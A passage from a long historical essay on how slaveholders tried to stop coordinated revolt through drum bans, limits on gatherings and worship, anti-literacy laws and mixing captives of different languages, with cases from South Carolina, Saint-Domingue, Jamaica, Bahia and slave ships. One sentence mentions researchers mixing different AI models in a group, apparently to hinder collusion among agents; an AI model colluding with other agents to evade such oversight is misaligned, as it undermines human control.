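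The 1750s are a better test of the drum ban, because the slave trade resumed in the second half of 1749 while the ban stayed in force. The enslaved population then grew so quickly that the legislature imposed another prohibitive tax in 1764. There was still no second revolt like Stono, so the limit on imports cannot explain all of the earlier calm. But this does not show that the drum ban explains the rest, because the other clauses of the Negro Act were also still in force, and in 1763 Spain gave up Florida, where the Stono rebels had been heading.

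Large revolts were also rare before the ban. South Carolina had one on this scale in its first 69 years. If such revolts came at random at that rate, the chance of none between 1740 and 1775 would be about 60%, even without new laws. If the rate is calculated only from 1708, when Black people became the majority, the chance falls to about 32%. Either way, 35 years without one is not strong evidence that any law worked.

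The Caribbean islands had drum bans for longer. Hans Sloane, the Jamaican governor's physician, reported in 1688 that planters there no longer allowed drums at festivals because Africans used them in war. Jamaica's assembly made this custom a law in 1717. Tacky's Revolt still broke out in 1760, and legislators responded that year with an act against "irregular assemblies of slaves". Obeah Histories identifies it as the first law against obeah, a set of spiritual practices that some rebels used to bind one another by oath and to protect themselves in battle. In Barbados, officials uncovered an island-wide plot four years after the act of 1688. Banning drums probably made it harder to call in strangers once a revolt had begun, but there is little sign that it stopped people from planning one.

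### Saint-Domingue, 1791

In 1687 the French colony of Saint-Domingue registered the Code Noir, which banned enslaved people with different owners from gathering. The ban had been in force for more than a century when the revolt that ended slavery in the colony began with a large meeting of this kind.

On Sunday 14 August 1791 about two hundred delegates, roughly two from each of about a hundred plantations, met on the Lenormand de Mézy plantation in the north of the colony. Many were coachmen or gang drivers. Someone read out a report that the king had granted enslaved people three free days a week and banned the whip, and that the colonists were refusing to obey. The report was false, but it gave the delegates a grievance they could share with everyone on their own plantations. They agreed to rise later that month. Some of the leaders also held a religious ceremony in the woods at Bois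 Caïman, probably a week later, although historians disagree about the date and a few doubt that it took place.

The Code Noir itself made such a meeting easier. It barred owners from making people work on Sundays, so people on different plantations had the same day free. It also banned Sunday markets, but thousands of enslaved people still came every week to the market in Cap Français, the main northern port. Colonists were used to seeing people from different plantations together on a Sunday. They also trusted the drivers, who gave orders on their behalf and could easily get permission to leave the plantation.

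Using delegates kept the number of people at risk small. Two hundred men could meet in an afternoon, and each driver could then go home to a gang used to following his orders. Each delegate had also seen men from the other plantations agree to the plan, so he could tell his own people that they would not rise alone.

On 16 August a few men in the district of Limbé set fire to a building too early, and prisoners revealed the plot under interrogation. The colonists failed to act on the warning in time. One plantation manager trusted the people he held in slavery so much that he refused to believe it. The revolt began on the night of 22 August, and within weeks the rebels had burned hundreds of plantations.

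Most of what historians know about the meeting comes from these interrogations and later accounts by colonists, so the figure of two hundred is approximate. But this evidence is stronger than the testimony about plots that never became revolts, because enslaved people on plantations in several districts revolted within a few days of each other, which would be hard to explain if their leaders had not met.

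### Why slaveholders left gaps in the bans

Slaveholders did not try to ban every gathering because many were useful to them, most clearly markets. The Negro Act forbade enslaved people in Charleston to trade for themselves, but with a ticket they could sell fruit, fish and vegetables, work as porters or carters, and shop for their owners. Planters could also send enslaved people to market with produce from their country estates. Without these exceptions, white families would have had to do this work themselves or pay someone else to do it.

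Charleston's officials even created a meeting place in 1764, when the street commissioners ordered licensed porters to wait for work at one spot on the waterfront, between the watch house and a gap in the town wall. Butler, in his article on the banjo player, suggests that groups of porters wandering around annoyed white residents. The order gave the porters a lawful reason to stand in a crowd every day until the evening curfew. In December 1766 a white man lost his wallet while pushing through such a crowd, which had gathered to hear the banjo.

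Funerals were hard to forbid because the dead had to be buried and people expected to mourn them, so officials in New York City restricted funerals instead. From 1722 they required enslaved people to be buried in daylight, and from 1731 they let no more than twelve enslaved people attend. Virginia's planters allowed larger funerals, and Gabriel found some of his recruits at one.

Slaveholders had mixed feelings about worship. Many believed that Christianity would make people obedient, and missionaries encouraged this belief to gain access to plantations. The Code Noir required owners to have the people they enslaved baptized and taught the Catholic faith. Jamaica's planters wanted tighter limits. In 1826 the island's assembly tried to ban religious meetings between sunset and sunrise, but the British government refused to approve the law because it restricted religious freedom. The chapels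 therefore stayed open, and enslaved members could lead prayer groups.

### Jamaica, 1831–32

Samuel Sharpe used Baptist prayer groups to organize the largest slave revolt in the British Caribbean. He was enslaved, could read, and served as a deacon at the Baptist chapel in Montego Bay. The missionaries had too few ministers to visit every plantation, so they relied on enslaved leaders to teach and pray with small groups. These leaders knew one another and had a respectable reason to travel. Sharpe also had followers among the Native Baptists, Black congregations independent of the missionaries.

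Sharpe planned for people to refuse to go back to work after the Christmas holiday of 1831 unless their owners agreed to pay them. He believed, or at least told people, that Britain had already granted freedom and that the planters were withholding it. He spread the plan after ordinary prayer meetings, when most people went home and a few trusted men stayed behind. Edward Hylton later described one such meeting, on the Retrieve estate, to the Methodist missionary Henry Bleby. By Hylton's account, Sharpe spoke for a long time, quietly enough that nobody outside could hear, and the men then swore on a Bible not to work as slaves after Christmas.

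A white minister at the prayers would have heard nothing suspicious. To stop Sharpe, the planters would have had to watch the people who stayed behind afterwards on dozens of estates, or close the prayer groups.

The prayer groups spread the plan widely but did not keep it uniform. Some people prepared only for a strike, while others collected weapons and formed a regiment. On the night of 27 December someone set fire to the Kensington estate, on a hill above Montego Bay. The fire was visible for miles, and more fires soon followed on nearby estates. Everyone who saw the flames could tell that others saw them too, just as people who hear a drum know that others hear it. A ban on loud instruments could not prevent this kind of signal.

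The missionaries had not organized the revolt and could not stop it. On the day of the first fire, the Baptist William Knibb told a large congregation that no law had freed them and urged them to return to work, and many of them were angry with him. As many as 60,000 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people took part in the strike or the fighting. Troops and militia broke the main resistance in January. The rebels had killed fourteen white people. Soldiers and militiamen killed about two hundred rebels, and the authorities executed more than three hundred others after trials. They hanged Sharpe in Montego Bay in May 1832.

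Historians know about Sharpe's private meetings mainly from trial testimony and from Bleby, who talked to him in prison and published his account two decades later. Bleby wanted to show that missionaries were innocent and that Sharpe had planned a peaceful strike, so he may have played down the preparations for war. But planters who blamed the missionaries also described the revolt as spreading through the Baptist groups. Bleby and these planters disagreed about almost everything else, so their agreement on this point is more convincing.

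In early 1832 mobs of white Jamaicans responded to the revolt by pulling down or burning more than a dozen Baptist and Methodist chapels. The revolt and the attacks both strengthened the British campaign against slavery, and Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833.

### Worship in secret

In the southern United States, slaveholders had more freedom to restrict worship because no distant government overruled them. O'Neall's *The Negro Law of South Carolina* records that the state's legislators banned meetings in secret places or behind locked doors in 1800, even if white people were present. Patrol officers could enter and break them up. The same act banned gatherings for religious worship or "mental instruction" between sunset and sunrise. After churches complained, legislators relaxed the rule in 1803 for evening services that ended by nine and had a mostly white congregation. After Nat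 Turner's revolt in 1831, several states also restricted Black preachers.

Many enslaved people went to church with their owners and then held their own services at night, in cabins, woods or swamps. Historians call the outdoor meeting places hush harbors. Peter Randolph, who had been enslaved in Virginia, described in the 1850s how the first to arrive broke branches from the trees and bent them toward the chosen spot. Those who came later could follow the signs silently, and a patroller who did not know about them would see only broken branches. In interviews in the 1930s, many formerly enslaved people remembered turning an iron pot upside down at such meetings in the belief that it would catch the noise.

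Anyone could attend a permitted service, including people who came only because an owner had sent them. Everyone who attended secret services, or hush harbors, had risked a whipping to come and could see that the others had too. The ban therefore brought together people who had shown one another that they could break a rule and keep quiet about it.

Most of the enslaved people who met secretly in the woods came to pray, and there is no good evidence that these meetings led to many plots. The meetings were also usually small and drew people from nearby plantations, so they were less useful for organizing across a region than Jamaica's prayer groups, whose leaders could travel openly. The bans may have limited large-scale organizing in this way, but they also deprived slaveholders of information. An owner who allowed a service in the yard could send an overseer to listen. Once people had moved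 to the woods, he had to hope that a patrol would find them by chance or that someone who had been there would talk.

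## Laws against reading and writing

A secret religious service needed only one person who could read the Bible to everyone else. Slaveholders on the North American mainland passed laws to keep such people rare. From 1740, legislators in South Carolina, and later Georgia, tried to stop enslaved people from learning to write, because a writer could forge a pass or send a message to another plantation. Between 1829 and 1834, legislators in six states also banned or restricted reading lessons, mainly to keep out antislavery ideas from the North and abroad.

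### The 1740 ban covered only writing

Section XLV of South Carolina's Negro Act of 1740, formally *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*, banned teaching an enslaved person to write or employing one as a scribe. It did not mention reading. Monaghan (2000) notes in *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free* that most modern scholars who discuss the clause mistakenly say it banned teaching reading as well.

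In 1740 teachers treated reading and writing as separate subjects. Children might start learning to read print at three, often from a woman, so that they could read the Bible. They learned to write at about seven, usually from a trained man, and people thought of writing as a business skill. Many people could therefore read print but could not write or read handwriting. Slaveholders who believed that the Bible taught obedience could allow reading and still forbid writing.

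Charleston even had a school that taught enslaved people to read. Alexander Garden, the leading Anglican clergyman in the South, bought two teenagers named Harry and Andrew for a missionary society and had them taught to read. He opened the school in September 1743, with Harry as its main teacher. By 1746 it had seventy students, fifteen of them adults who came at night. Harry taught there until 1768. The legislature met in the same town, so the legislators clearly did not think their act covered reading.

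Georgia's legislators copied the writing ban in 1755. In 1770 they extended it to teaching an enslaved person to "read writing", meaning handwriting. The change is consistent with a concern about passes and letters, since a person who could read only print could read the Bible but not an owner's letters.

### Forged passes

Owners' newspaper notices show that they worried about forged passes. One owner, whom Herzog (2026) quotes in *Reading Wars*, warned that a runaway named Billy could read and write and "very probably may have a forged pass". Another offered $100 for a man named Jerry and noted that he came from a neighbourhood where many free Black people could write. Jerry did not need to know how to write if one of them would copy a pass for him.

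It is harder to tell how many people escaped this way. Owners advertised 2,661 runaways in North Carolina between 1775 and 1840, and according to Monaghan they described only 99, or 3.7%, as able to write their own passes. The true share was probably higher, because people had good reason to hide the skill from their owners. In Kentucky, about a fifth of runaways could read and a tenth could write. Bans on teaching do not explain the gap, because Kentucky never had one and North Carolina had none until 1830.

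Frederick Douglass, who grew up enslaved in Maryland and became the best-known Black abolitionist, learned to write partly to forge a pass. He copied the letters that carpenters marked on ship timbers, then challenged white boys to write better ones. In 1836 he wrote passes for himself and several companions who planned to escape with him, but someone revealed the plan. He escaped two years later, carrying papers that a free Black sailor had lent him.

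### Walker's *Appeal* and the laws of 1829–1834

Before 1829 no state had banned teaching an enslaved person to read in private. Legislators had mostly treated lessons as illegal meetings. Virginia, for example, declared in 1819 that any school for enslaved people was an unlawful assembly. Savannah's city council had gone further in 1817 by making it an offence to teach any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write. In 1820 South Carolina set a fine of up to $1,000 and a year in prison for white people who brought in papers meant to disturb the peace among enslaved people.

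White Charlestonians blamed literacy for Denmark Vesey's plot in 1822. They said Vesey had read to his recruits from Exodus and newspaper reports about Haiti. EdSurge's *Laws Against Black Literacy in Pre-Civil War South Still Haunt Education* (2025), an article on a book by the legal scholar Derek Black, traces the panic over Black readers to Charleston in the 1820s. But South Carolina's legislators first responded to the plot with the law that jailed Black sailors in port, and they did not ban reading lessons until 1834.

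The arrival of a pamphlet changed the law in several states. David Walker was a free Black man from North Carolina who sold second-hand clothes in Boston. In the autumn of 1829 he published an *Appeal* to "the Coloured Citizens of the World", which used the Bible and the Declaration of Independence to condemn slavery and called on Black people to resist. In a passage reprinted in *David Walker Demands Emancipation*, he asked every Black person to get a copy and read it, "or get some one to read it to them".

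Walker sent copies south by sea and by post. Sixty reached Savannah, and others turned up in Richmond, New Orleans and at least five towns in North Carolina. He sent two hundred to Jacob Cowan, an enslaved man in North Carolina whose owner let him run a tavern. The authorities could find no law to charge Cowan under, so they had him sold to Alabama. In Charleston a court sentenced a white sailor to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for handing out copies.

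Georgia's legislators reacted within months. In December 1829 they set the death penalty for bringing in papers meant to cause a revolt, and in the same law they banned teaching any Black person to read. Since they could not search every ship and parcel, they tried to make sure that nobody could read what got through. Other states followed:

| State | Date | What legislators banned | Highest penalty for a white teacher |
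|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | December 1829 | Teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write | $500 and jail |
| Louisiana | 1830 | Teaching enslaved people to read or write | A year in jail |
| North Carolina | 1830–31 session | Teaching enslaved people to read or write, though not arithmetic; giving or selling them books | $200 or jail |
| Virginia | 1830–31 session | Meetings of free Black people for lessons; white people teaching enslaved people for pay | $100 for paid lessons; $50 and two months in jail for teaching at a meeting |
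| Alabama | 1831–32 session | Teaching any Black person to spell, read or write | $500 |
| South Carolina | 1834 | Teaching any Black person to read or write | $100 and six months in jail |

Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia, which people often cite as the cause of these laws, began in August 1831, after legislators in the first four states had acted. Walker's pamphlet is a better explanation for the laws in those states. The revolt probably helped to bring about the last two laws. Turner was a preacher who had learned to read so young that he could not remember learning, and the historian Janet Cornelius, whom Monaghan quotes, argues that there was a new emphasis after 1831 on "religion and literacy as a major cause" of revolts.

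North Carolina's legislators wrote that teaching enslaved people to read and write tended to make them dissatisfied and "to produce insurrection and rebellion". They had little evidence of this. Officials in Alabama suspected that Walker's pamphlet had prompted a plot there, but nobody has linked it to a revolt that took place.

Legislators may also have banned reading for a reason that had little to do with revolt. In *Self-Taught* (2005), the historian Heather Williams argues that an enslaved person who could read disproved the claim that Black people were fit only to be property. A law against reading helped preserve that claim even if it stopped no plots.

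### The states without a ban

Kentucky, Maryland, Tennessee and Arkansas never banned teaching enslaved people to read. Monaghan also includes Florida, Missouri and Mississippi in this group, but the last two had partial bans. Herzog cites an 1823 Mississippi law against six or more Black people meeting for lessons, and an 1847 Missouri law against schools for Black people.

The four states without a ban did not have more revolts than the others, although they should have, at least after 1834, if the bans prevented revolts. None of the best-known American revolts and plots took place in these states, and after 1831 there was no revolt on the scale of Turner's anywhere in the South. White people in Tennessee and Kentucky killed suspected plotters during a panic in 1856, but the panic spread to states with bans too. In two of the states without bans, Maryland in 1845 and Kentucky in 1848, groups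 of several dozen people, some of them armed, set out together for free soil. The border was close in both cases, which explains the attempts better than the lack of a ban does.

This comparison is weak evidence, however. Enslaved people made up a smaller share of the population in these four states than in most of the Deep South, and those in Kentucky and Maryland had a better chance of escaping, so revolt was less likely there whatever the law on reading. Custom also prevented much of the teaching that a ban would have prevented. In 1849 white Kentuckians whipped a minister in the room where he taught Black students. Adeline Blakeley, who had been enslaved in Arkansas, recalled in 1938 a law against teaching, although the state had none. Douglass's owner in Maryland made the same mistake when he told his wife to stop teaching the boy.

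### Lessons in spite of the law

Historians usually estimate that 5 to 10% of enslaved people could read before the Civil War, an estimate Monaghan calls "a guess at best". The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois first put the figure at one in ten and later at well under one in twenty. James Birney, an abolitionist editor, claimed in 1836 that fewer than two hundred of Alabama's roughly 200,000 enslaved people could read an antislavery tract. But slaveholders were accusing abolitionists of stirring up enslaved readers, so he had a reason to give a low number.

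Courts rarely enforced the bans. In the best-known case, Margaret Douglass, a white woman, was tried for teaching about 25 free Black children in Norfolk, Virginia. The jury wanted to fine her one dollar, but the judge sent her to jail for a month. Owners who taught their own workers had little to fear, and some found it useful to have a servant who could keep accounts. Lucy Skipwith, enslaved on a Virginia planter's plantation, wrote to him about how well her lessons for the other enslaved people were going.

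More than 120 white South Carolinians petitioned against their state's ban on teaching enslaved people to read. They said that some enslaved people could read on "probably every plantation in the State" and that owners could not prevent it. The petitioners may have exaggerated because they wanted the law changed, but a Baptist minister in the state also wrote in 1845 that nearly everyone ignored it. He was defending slavery against a northern critic, so he too had reason to make the law sound harmless. A few years later, a mob in the state tarred and feathered a Methodist preacher for teaching enslaved people to read.

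The main danger for enslaved students came from owners and patrols. Many formerly enslaved people interviewed in the 1930s remembered whippings for looking at a book, and some had heard of owners who cut off a reader's thumb or finger. Lucas James said that his owner in Mississippi had hanged a man for teaching others to spell. The interviewers recorded these memories more than seventy years after slavery ended, and some were second-hand, but even a rumour of such punishments would have frightened people away from lessons.

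Enslaved people learned anyway, and many studied from Noah Webster's cheap spelling book, which sold about a million copies a year by the 1840s. Richard Parker collected old nails, traded them for marbles and gave the marbles to white boys in return for reading lessons. Charity Bowery remembered groups sitting under oaks on Sundays with spelling books. Douglass taught a secret school with more than forty students, some of them adults. Such schools tested people's trust in one another, much as the hush harbors did.

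### Bahia, 1835

Muslims in Salvador, capital of the Brazilian province of Bahia, planned a revolt with the help of a script that the authorities could not read. The organizers were mostly Nagôs, as Brazilians called Yoruba speakers from what are now Nigeria and Benin. Brazilians called the Muslims among them Malês. Several had gone to Quranic schools in Africa as children, before slave traders shipped them to Bahia.

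Salvador had about 65,500 residents. About 42% were enslaved, and most of these had been born in Africa (Reis, *The Malê Revolt*). Many worked in the streets as porters and paid their owners a fixed sum each day or week. They waited for customers at set places called *cantos*, each with its own captain. *Slave Resistance in Brazil* (Reis, 1988) describes Muslims teaching Arabic and sewing ritual clothing while they waited.

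The organizers met at the *cantos*, in the homes of freed Africans and in slave quarters. Reis writes in *A Revolta dos Malês em 1835* that the meetings combined plotting with prayer and with lessons in reciting, memorizing and writing passages of the Quran. A policeman who looked in could not have read the pages, so he would have had no easy way to tell whether the Africans were studying or planning a revolt.

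The rebels planned to rise in the early hours of Sunday 25 January 1835, near the end of Ramadan. They would fight in the city and then join enslaved people from the sugar plantations, many of whom already knew of the plan. They also meant to free Pacífico Licutan, an elderly preacher in the city jail. Licutan had committed no crime. His followers had tried at least twice to buy his freedom, but his owner refused. The authorities then seized him, along with the owner's other property, to pay the owner's debts. His cell was always full of visitors who wanted his blessing. A week before the revolt, one of them told him that he would be released when the fast ended. A guard could have taken this for a pious hope.

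The authorities learned of the plan through conversation, not from the Arabic papers. *Slave Rebellion in Brazil* (Reis, 1993) traces the warning to two freed African women, Guilhermina de Souza and Sabina da Cruz. They had learned of the plan from talk in the street and from Sabina's search for her rebel husband. On the evening of 24 January, Guilhermina told a white neighbour, and the authorities sent out patrols that night.

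One patrol came to a house where some of the rebels had gathered. As the soldiers tried to force the door, about sixty men rushed out with swords and knives, hours before they had meant to start. They attacked the jail but could not free Licutan. Then they ran through the streets shouting to wake others, joined a second group, and attacked police posts. Cavalry stopped them on the shore road to the plantations. About six hundred men took part. More than seventy rebels and about ten other people died.

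*When Brazil's African Muslims scared the world* (Africa Is a Country, 2025) describes how police found Arabic prayers and amulets on many of the rebels. The police had to rely on Africans to read the papers. An enslaved Hausa man translated one that included a reference to "taking the land and killing everyone in the white man's land", according to Not Even Past's review of Reis's book. If he translated it correctly, the rebels had put at least part of their plan in writing. But other papers contained only prayers and religious teachings. Antônio, a Hausa fisherman, told the court that he wrote nothing but prayers, which he sold as amulets for about a day's wages each.

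The judges treated possession of Arabic papers as proof of rebellion, and Reis concludes that they convicted many innocent people as a result. Arabic writing, which had kept the plan hidden before the revolt, also made it easy for the authorities to identify Muslims afterwards. Courts ordered floggings of 300 to 1,200 lashes, spread over many days, and at least one man died from the flogging. Licutan received the longest sentence, 1,200 lashes, although he had been in jail throughout the revolt. The courts condemned sixteen people to death, and a firing squad shot four of them on 14 May.

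Officials also deported freed Africans against whom they had no firm evidence, including some whom the courts had acquitted. A provincial law of May 1835 put a yearly tax on freed Africans and barred them from buying land or houses. Hundreds returned to Africa. Newspapers in Rio de Janeiro demanded more deportations, and the authorities there and in other provinces watched Africans more closely.

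The introductory note to Reis's account in English says that Arabic literacy, the freedom of city work and the respect that the Malês enjoyed all made the planning easier. The lessons may have helped more than the letters, because they gave people a reason to meet every week and teachers they trusted. Most Nagôs were not Muslims and could not have read an Arabic note, yet many joined the revolt, so friends or workmates must have told them about it. A ban on teaching would have done little unless the police had also broken up the *cantos*, but the city's merchants needed the porters who waited there.

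### Why a few readers were enough

Even in Bahia, then, the rebels relied mostly on speech, and rebels in other revolts relied on it even more. The delegates in Saint-Domingue and Samuel Sharpe's men in Jamaica agreed on their plans by talking. Gabriel's recruiters did keep written lists, and a prisoner later named men he had seen on one. Written records could expose a plot, so careful plotters had reason to avoid them.

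One reader could also read for a whole community. Harriet Jacobs, who was enslaved in North Carolina, recalled that people often asked her what the newspapers said about abolitionists in the North. If 5% of people could read and readers were scattered at random, a plantation of fifty people would have a 92% chance of including at least one reader (1 − 0.95^50). In fact, readers were more common in towns and owners' houses than in the fields, so many remote plantations had none. But someone from such a plantation could meet a reader at a market or a funeral. Herzog therefore argues that the bans failed even if they kept more than 95% of enslaved people from reading.

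The laws did more harm to people who wanted to escape alone or to learn. A runaway had to show strangers on the road a written pass, which was hard to forge without knowing how to write. Most enslaved people also never got the chance to read for themselves. In the two decades after emancipation, the share of Black Americans who could read rose from 10% to 30%, according to Times Higher Education's *Word by Word*. New schools account for much of that rise, but its speed shows that many people had wanted to learn.

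Some evidence suggests that the bans may have prevented revolts. Gabriel, Sharpe, Turner and several of the leaders in Bahia could read, although few of the people around them could. If reading helped people become leaders, a law that reduced the number of readers may have prevented revolts without leaving any record of it. But these men were also craftsmen, preachers or traders who met many people and had some freedom to travel, and either of these could explain why others followed them. The evidence that the bans worked would be stronger if records showed that plots became rarer in counties that enforced them than in similar counties that did not. Letters or trial testimony showing that plotters on distant plantations depended on written messages because nobody could travel between them would also strengthen it.

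## Mixing people of different languages and origins

People who cannot write to each other can still plan a revolt by talking if they share a language, so some slaveholders tried to buy people who spoke different languages. Greek philosophers had recommended this about two thousand years before the Stono revolt, and researchers have recently tried a version of it on AI agents by putting two different models in one group.

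### Advice from Greece and Rome

In Plato's *Laws*, a dialogue from about 350 BC, an Athenian calls the slave a troublesome kind of property. He points to the frequent revolts of the Messenians, whom Sparta had conquered, and to the harm done in states where many slaves speak one language. He sees only two remedies, which are to avoid owning slaves who share a home country or, if possible, a language, and to treat slaves well.

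Plato's student Aristotle gave similar advice in Book VII of the *Politics* (reproduced on the website Classical Wisdom). In his ideal state, slaves "not all of the same race and not spirited" would work the farms, so there would be no danger of a revolution. He too wanted a second safeguard, and proposed offering them freedom as a reward. A guide to household management attributed to Aristotle (included in Harland's *Europeans, Asians, and Greeks*) also warns against keeping many slaves of one people. It advises owners to let slaves have wives and children, whom they would not want to leave.

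In his farming manual of 37 BC, translated in *Roman Farm Management*, the Roman landowner Varro repeats the warning for a different reason, that many slaves of one nation will quarrel among themselves. He does not mention revolt, although he had lived through the one led by Spartacus. He also reports that families of slaves from Epirus, in northwestern Greece, fetched the highest prices because family ties kept them steady. According to a history of Rome on the website Elpenor, other Romans had a maxim that owners should encourage quarrels among their slaves.

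Revolts in the Roman world gave the theory mixed support. In 135 BC enslaved people in Sicily rose under Eunus, a Syrian, and a second group rose under Cleon, who came from Cilicia in what is now Turkey. According to the ancient historian Diodorus, islanders hoped the two groups would destroy each other. Instead Cleon put himself under Eunus's command, and together they held much of Sicily until 132 BC. Many of the rebels came from eastern lands where Greek was a common second language, so they could probably talk to one another. Spartacus also led men of several peoples, including Thracians, Gauls and Germans. They fought together for two years, but some of the Gauls and Germans broke away and the Romans defeated them separately.

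### Sparta's helots and the slaves of Athens

Plato's example came from Sparta, which forced a people called helots to farm its land. Most spoke Greek and lived in Messenia, across a mountain range from their masters. They probably revolted in about 490 BC, a date that *Conquerors and Serfs* uses to make sense of later stories about the Messenians. They revolted again after an earthquake in about 464 BC and held out on Mount Ithome for years, until the Spartans agreed to let them leave. In 425 BC some of these exiles returned with an Athenian force and raided Spartan territory. The historian Thucydides thought them especially damaging because they spoke the local dialect.

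Athenians bought most of their slaves from abroad. In 414 BC the city auctioned the property of Cephisodorus, including sixteen slaves. Five came from Thrace, three from Caria, two from Syria, two from Illyria, and the other four from four different places. Only 15 of the 120 possible pairs, or one in eight, shared a homeland.

Enslaved people in classical Athens never staged a revolt like the Messenian ones, but many resisted by running away. The blog post *Debunking Myths* (2024) cites Thucydides's estimate that 20,000 fled to the Spartans in 413 BC, when a Spartan army was camped near the city. Running to a nearby fort took courage but little agreement with others, so a mixed population could do it in large numbers. We would expect this pattern if mixing made coordinated resistance harder but did not hinder individual flight.

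However, helots differed from Athenian slaves in many other ways. The historian Paul Cartledge compared the two groups using Eugene Genovese's work on the conditions that favoured slave revolts in the Americas. These included absent owners, large concentrations of enslaved people, divisions among the rulers and rough country where rebels could hold out. Hodkinson, in *Spartiates, Helots and the Direction of the Agrarian Economy*, considers that this approach successfully explains why the Messenians could revolt. The helots greatly outnumbered the Spartans, most of their masters lived far away, and they had families and villages of their own. A common language helped them, but so did these advantages, and two cities are too few to separate the effects.

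The difference in language may also have been smaller than it looks. *Conquerors and Serfs* suggests that helots deserted so often that the Spartans must have bought replacements, who gradually mixed with the rest. As McKeown (2011) points out in *Resistance among chattel slaves in the classical Greek world*, historians know about resistance mainly from what slave-owners wrote, so smaller plots in Athens may have left no record.

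### The Tower of Babel on a slave ship

Atlantic slave traders revived the idea. William Smith, who surveyed West African forts for Britain's Royal African Company, visited the Gambia River in the 1720s. In *A Voyage to Guinea* (Smith, 1744), he says that people on opposite banks could not understand one another, which he thought lucky for European slave traders. He warned that captives from the Gambia would try anything to get free and had sometimes killed whole crews. He advised captains to buy some people from every nation along the river. He thought there would then be "no more likelihood of their succeeding in a Plot" than of their finishing the Tower of Babel, the biblical tower left unfinished after God confused its builders' speech.

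Another trader, Captain William Snelgrave, described a revolt by captives who knew each other. In 1722 he met the captain of the *Ferrers*, who had quickly bought about three hundred captives because of a local war. Snelgrave warned him to be careful with so many people "of one Town and Language" (quoted in Buckwalter 2010, *Shipboard Insurrections, the British Government and Anglo-American Society*). About ten days out at sea, the captives seized the captain as he walked among them at mealtime and beat him to death with their food tubs. The crew fired a cannon at them, and about eighty died from the shot or by drowning.

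The revolt on the *Ferrers* is good evidence that captives who already knew one another could plan quickly, but weaker evidence about the effect of a shared language. These captives came from one town and had just been through a war together, so they probably knew whom to trust and who could fight. Strangers who shared a language would have had neither advantage. The captain had also gone among the captives with little protection.

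Few captains could follow Smith's advice fully. Most bought people at only one or two places on the coast, and each extra week there meant more deaths from disease and more chances for captives to revolt. Smith also exaggerated the language barrier, since Mandinka was a common trading language along the Gambia.

### How often captives revolted at sea

Estimates of the share of slave voyages that had a revolt range from under 2% to 10%, largely because historians treat missing records differently. David Richardson found 392 shipboard revolts in data on more than 27,000 voyages, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, which works out to about 1.5%. The news site PsyPost gives about 2%. These low figures include only recorded revolts. For many voyages, the surviving records show little more than dates, ports and the number of people on board, and all of these voyages count as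 peaceful in such estimates.

Historians get higher figures from places with fuller records. In *The Costs of Coercion*, Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson (2001) used logbooks from the French port of Nantes and found that 8.6% of returning slave ships had met with a revolt or an attack. They estimated a general rate of 8 to 10%. Their definition is broader because it includes attacks by free Africans from the shore. Richardson counted 93 of those, which brings his total to 485. If the Nantes rate had applied to all 27,000 voyages, about 2,300 would have met with a revolt or an attack, and the surviving records would cover roughly one in five of them. This estimate is rough because nine in ten of the recorded revolts took place in or close to the eighteenth century.

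Captives rarely won lasting freedom by revolting. Even captives who took over a ship usually died on board or were captured by other slavers. But the revolts made the trade more expensive, partly because captains had to hire about twice as many sailors. Richardson estimates that these costs kept about a million other Africans from being shipped across the Atlantic.

### Marcum and Skarbek's test

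*Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) is the best-known attempt to test whether captives who were similar to one another revolted more often. It starts from the problem of free riding. Captives were strongly tempted to leave the risk of revolt to others because crews tortured and killed those they caught plotting.

They derived three hypotheses from this and examined them for the years 1750 to 1775. They expected revolts to be more common on ships with fewer captives, with fewer men, and with captives who were more alike. In a small group, people can see who is holding back, and each person's help affects the result more. People with a common language and culture can also make promises to each other and shame those who break them.

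PsyPost reports that Marcum and Skarbek used data on 5,946 voyages and found more revolts on ships with fewer captives and fewer men. Both results are surprising, since a larger group, especially one with more men, should have found it easier to overpower a crew. For their argument about similarity in captives' languages and origins, Marcum and Skarbek say they rely instead on "historical and archival materials", such as traders' accounts. Voyage records usually show where a captain bought captives but not what languages they spoke, so researchers cannot directly compare mixed groups with uniform ones across thousands of voyages.

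The two statistical results have other possible explanations. Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson also found more revolts on ships with more women, but they attribute this to the crews, who thought women were weak, guarded them less and often kept them near the weapons, which women could pass to the men. The historian Rebecca Hall, whom Jones interviewed for *Into the Depths* (2022), found that women often led revolts themselves. A ship with fewer men may therefore have had more revolts because more of its captives could move around, whether or not free riding was a problem.

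The number of captives a ship carried may be partly a result of revolts. Almost two-thirds of revolts took place while ships were in African waters, many before the captain had finished buying people. If captives escaped or died in a revolt, or the captain then left early, the ship would have carried fewer across the ocean.

Missing records are a further weakness. If revolts were recorded on 2% of the 5,946 voyages, the data include only about 119 of them, and at the Nantes rate several hundred more would be missing. This would distort the results if, for example, revolts on small ships were more likely to be recorded. The period was also unusual, because between 1751 and 1775 war disrupted other markets and traders bought more captives from Upper Guinea, the coast around and south of the Gambia. Traders generally tried to avoid this region because people from there revolted so often.

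Regional differences in how often captives revolted are also hard to explain by language. People from Upper Guinea made up about 10% of all captives but took part in 40% of the revolts. People from Angola and the Congo basin made up nearly half of the captives but accounted for only 10% of the revolts. Relative to their numbers, revolts were therefore about twenty times as common among captives from Upper Guinea. Yet Upper Guinea had many very different languages, while the main languages of Angola and the Congo basin were closely related. If a shared language had been the main requirement for a revolt, revolts should have been more common among captives from Angola and the Congo basin.

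Richardson argues in *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2017) that the causes lay in the politics and economies of the regions where traders bought people. He suggests that political order broke down in Senegambia and that traders there began to sell people whom custom had protected. Marcum and Skarbek think such causes mattered less than the captives' ability to overcome free riding. Regional figures cannot settle this, because a ship from a region with many languages might still carry people from a single town, as the *Ferrers* did. But they show that origin mattered for reasons other than whether people could understand each other.

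### Tacky's Revolt, 1760–61

In Jamaica, people from one part of Africa organized a much larger revolt. The British called captives from the Gold Coast (now Ghana) "Coromantees", after a port there. Most spoke closely related Akan languages, although some came from states that had fought each other. Many of the men had experience of war, including with muskets.

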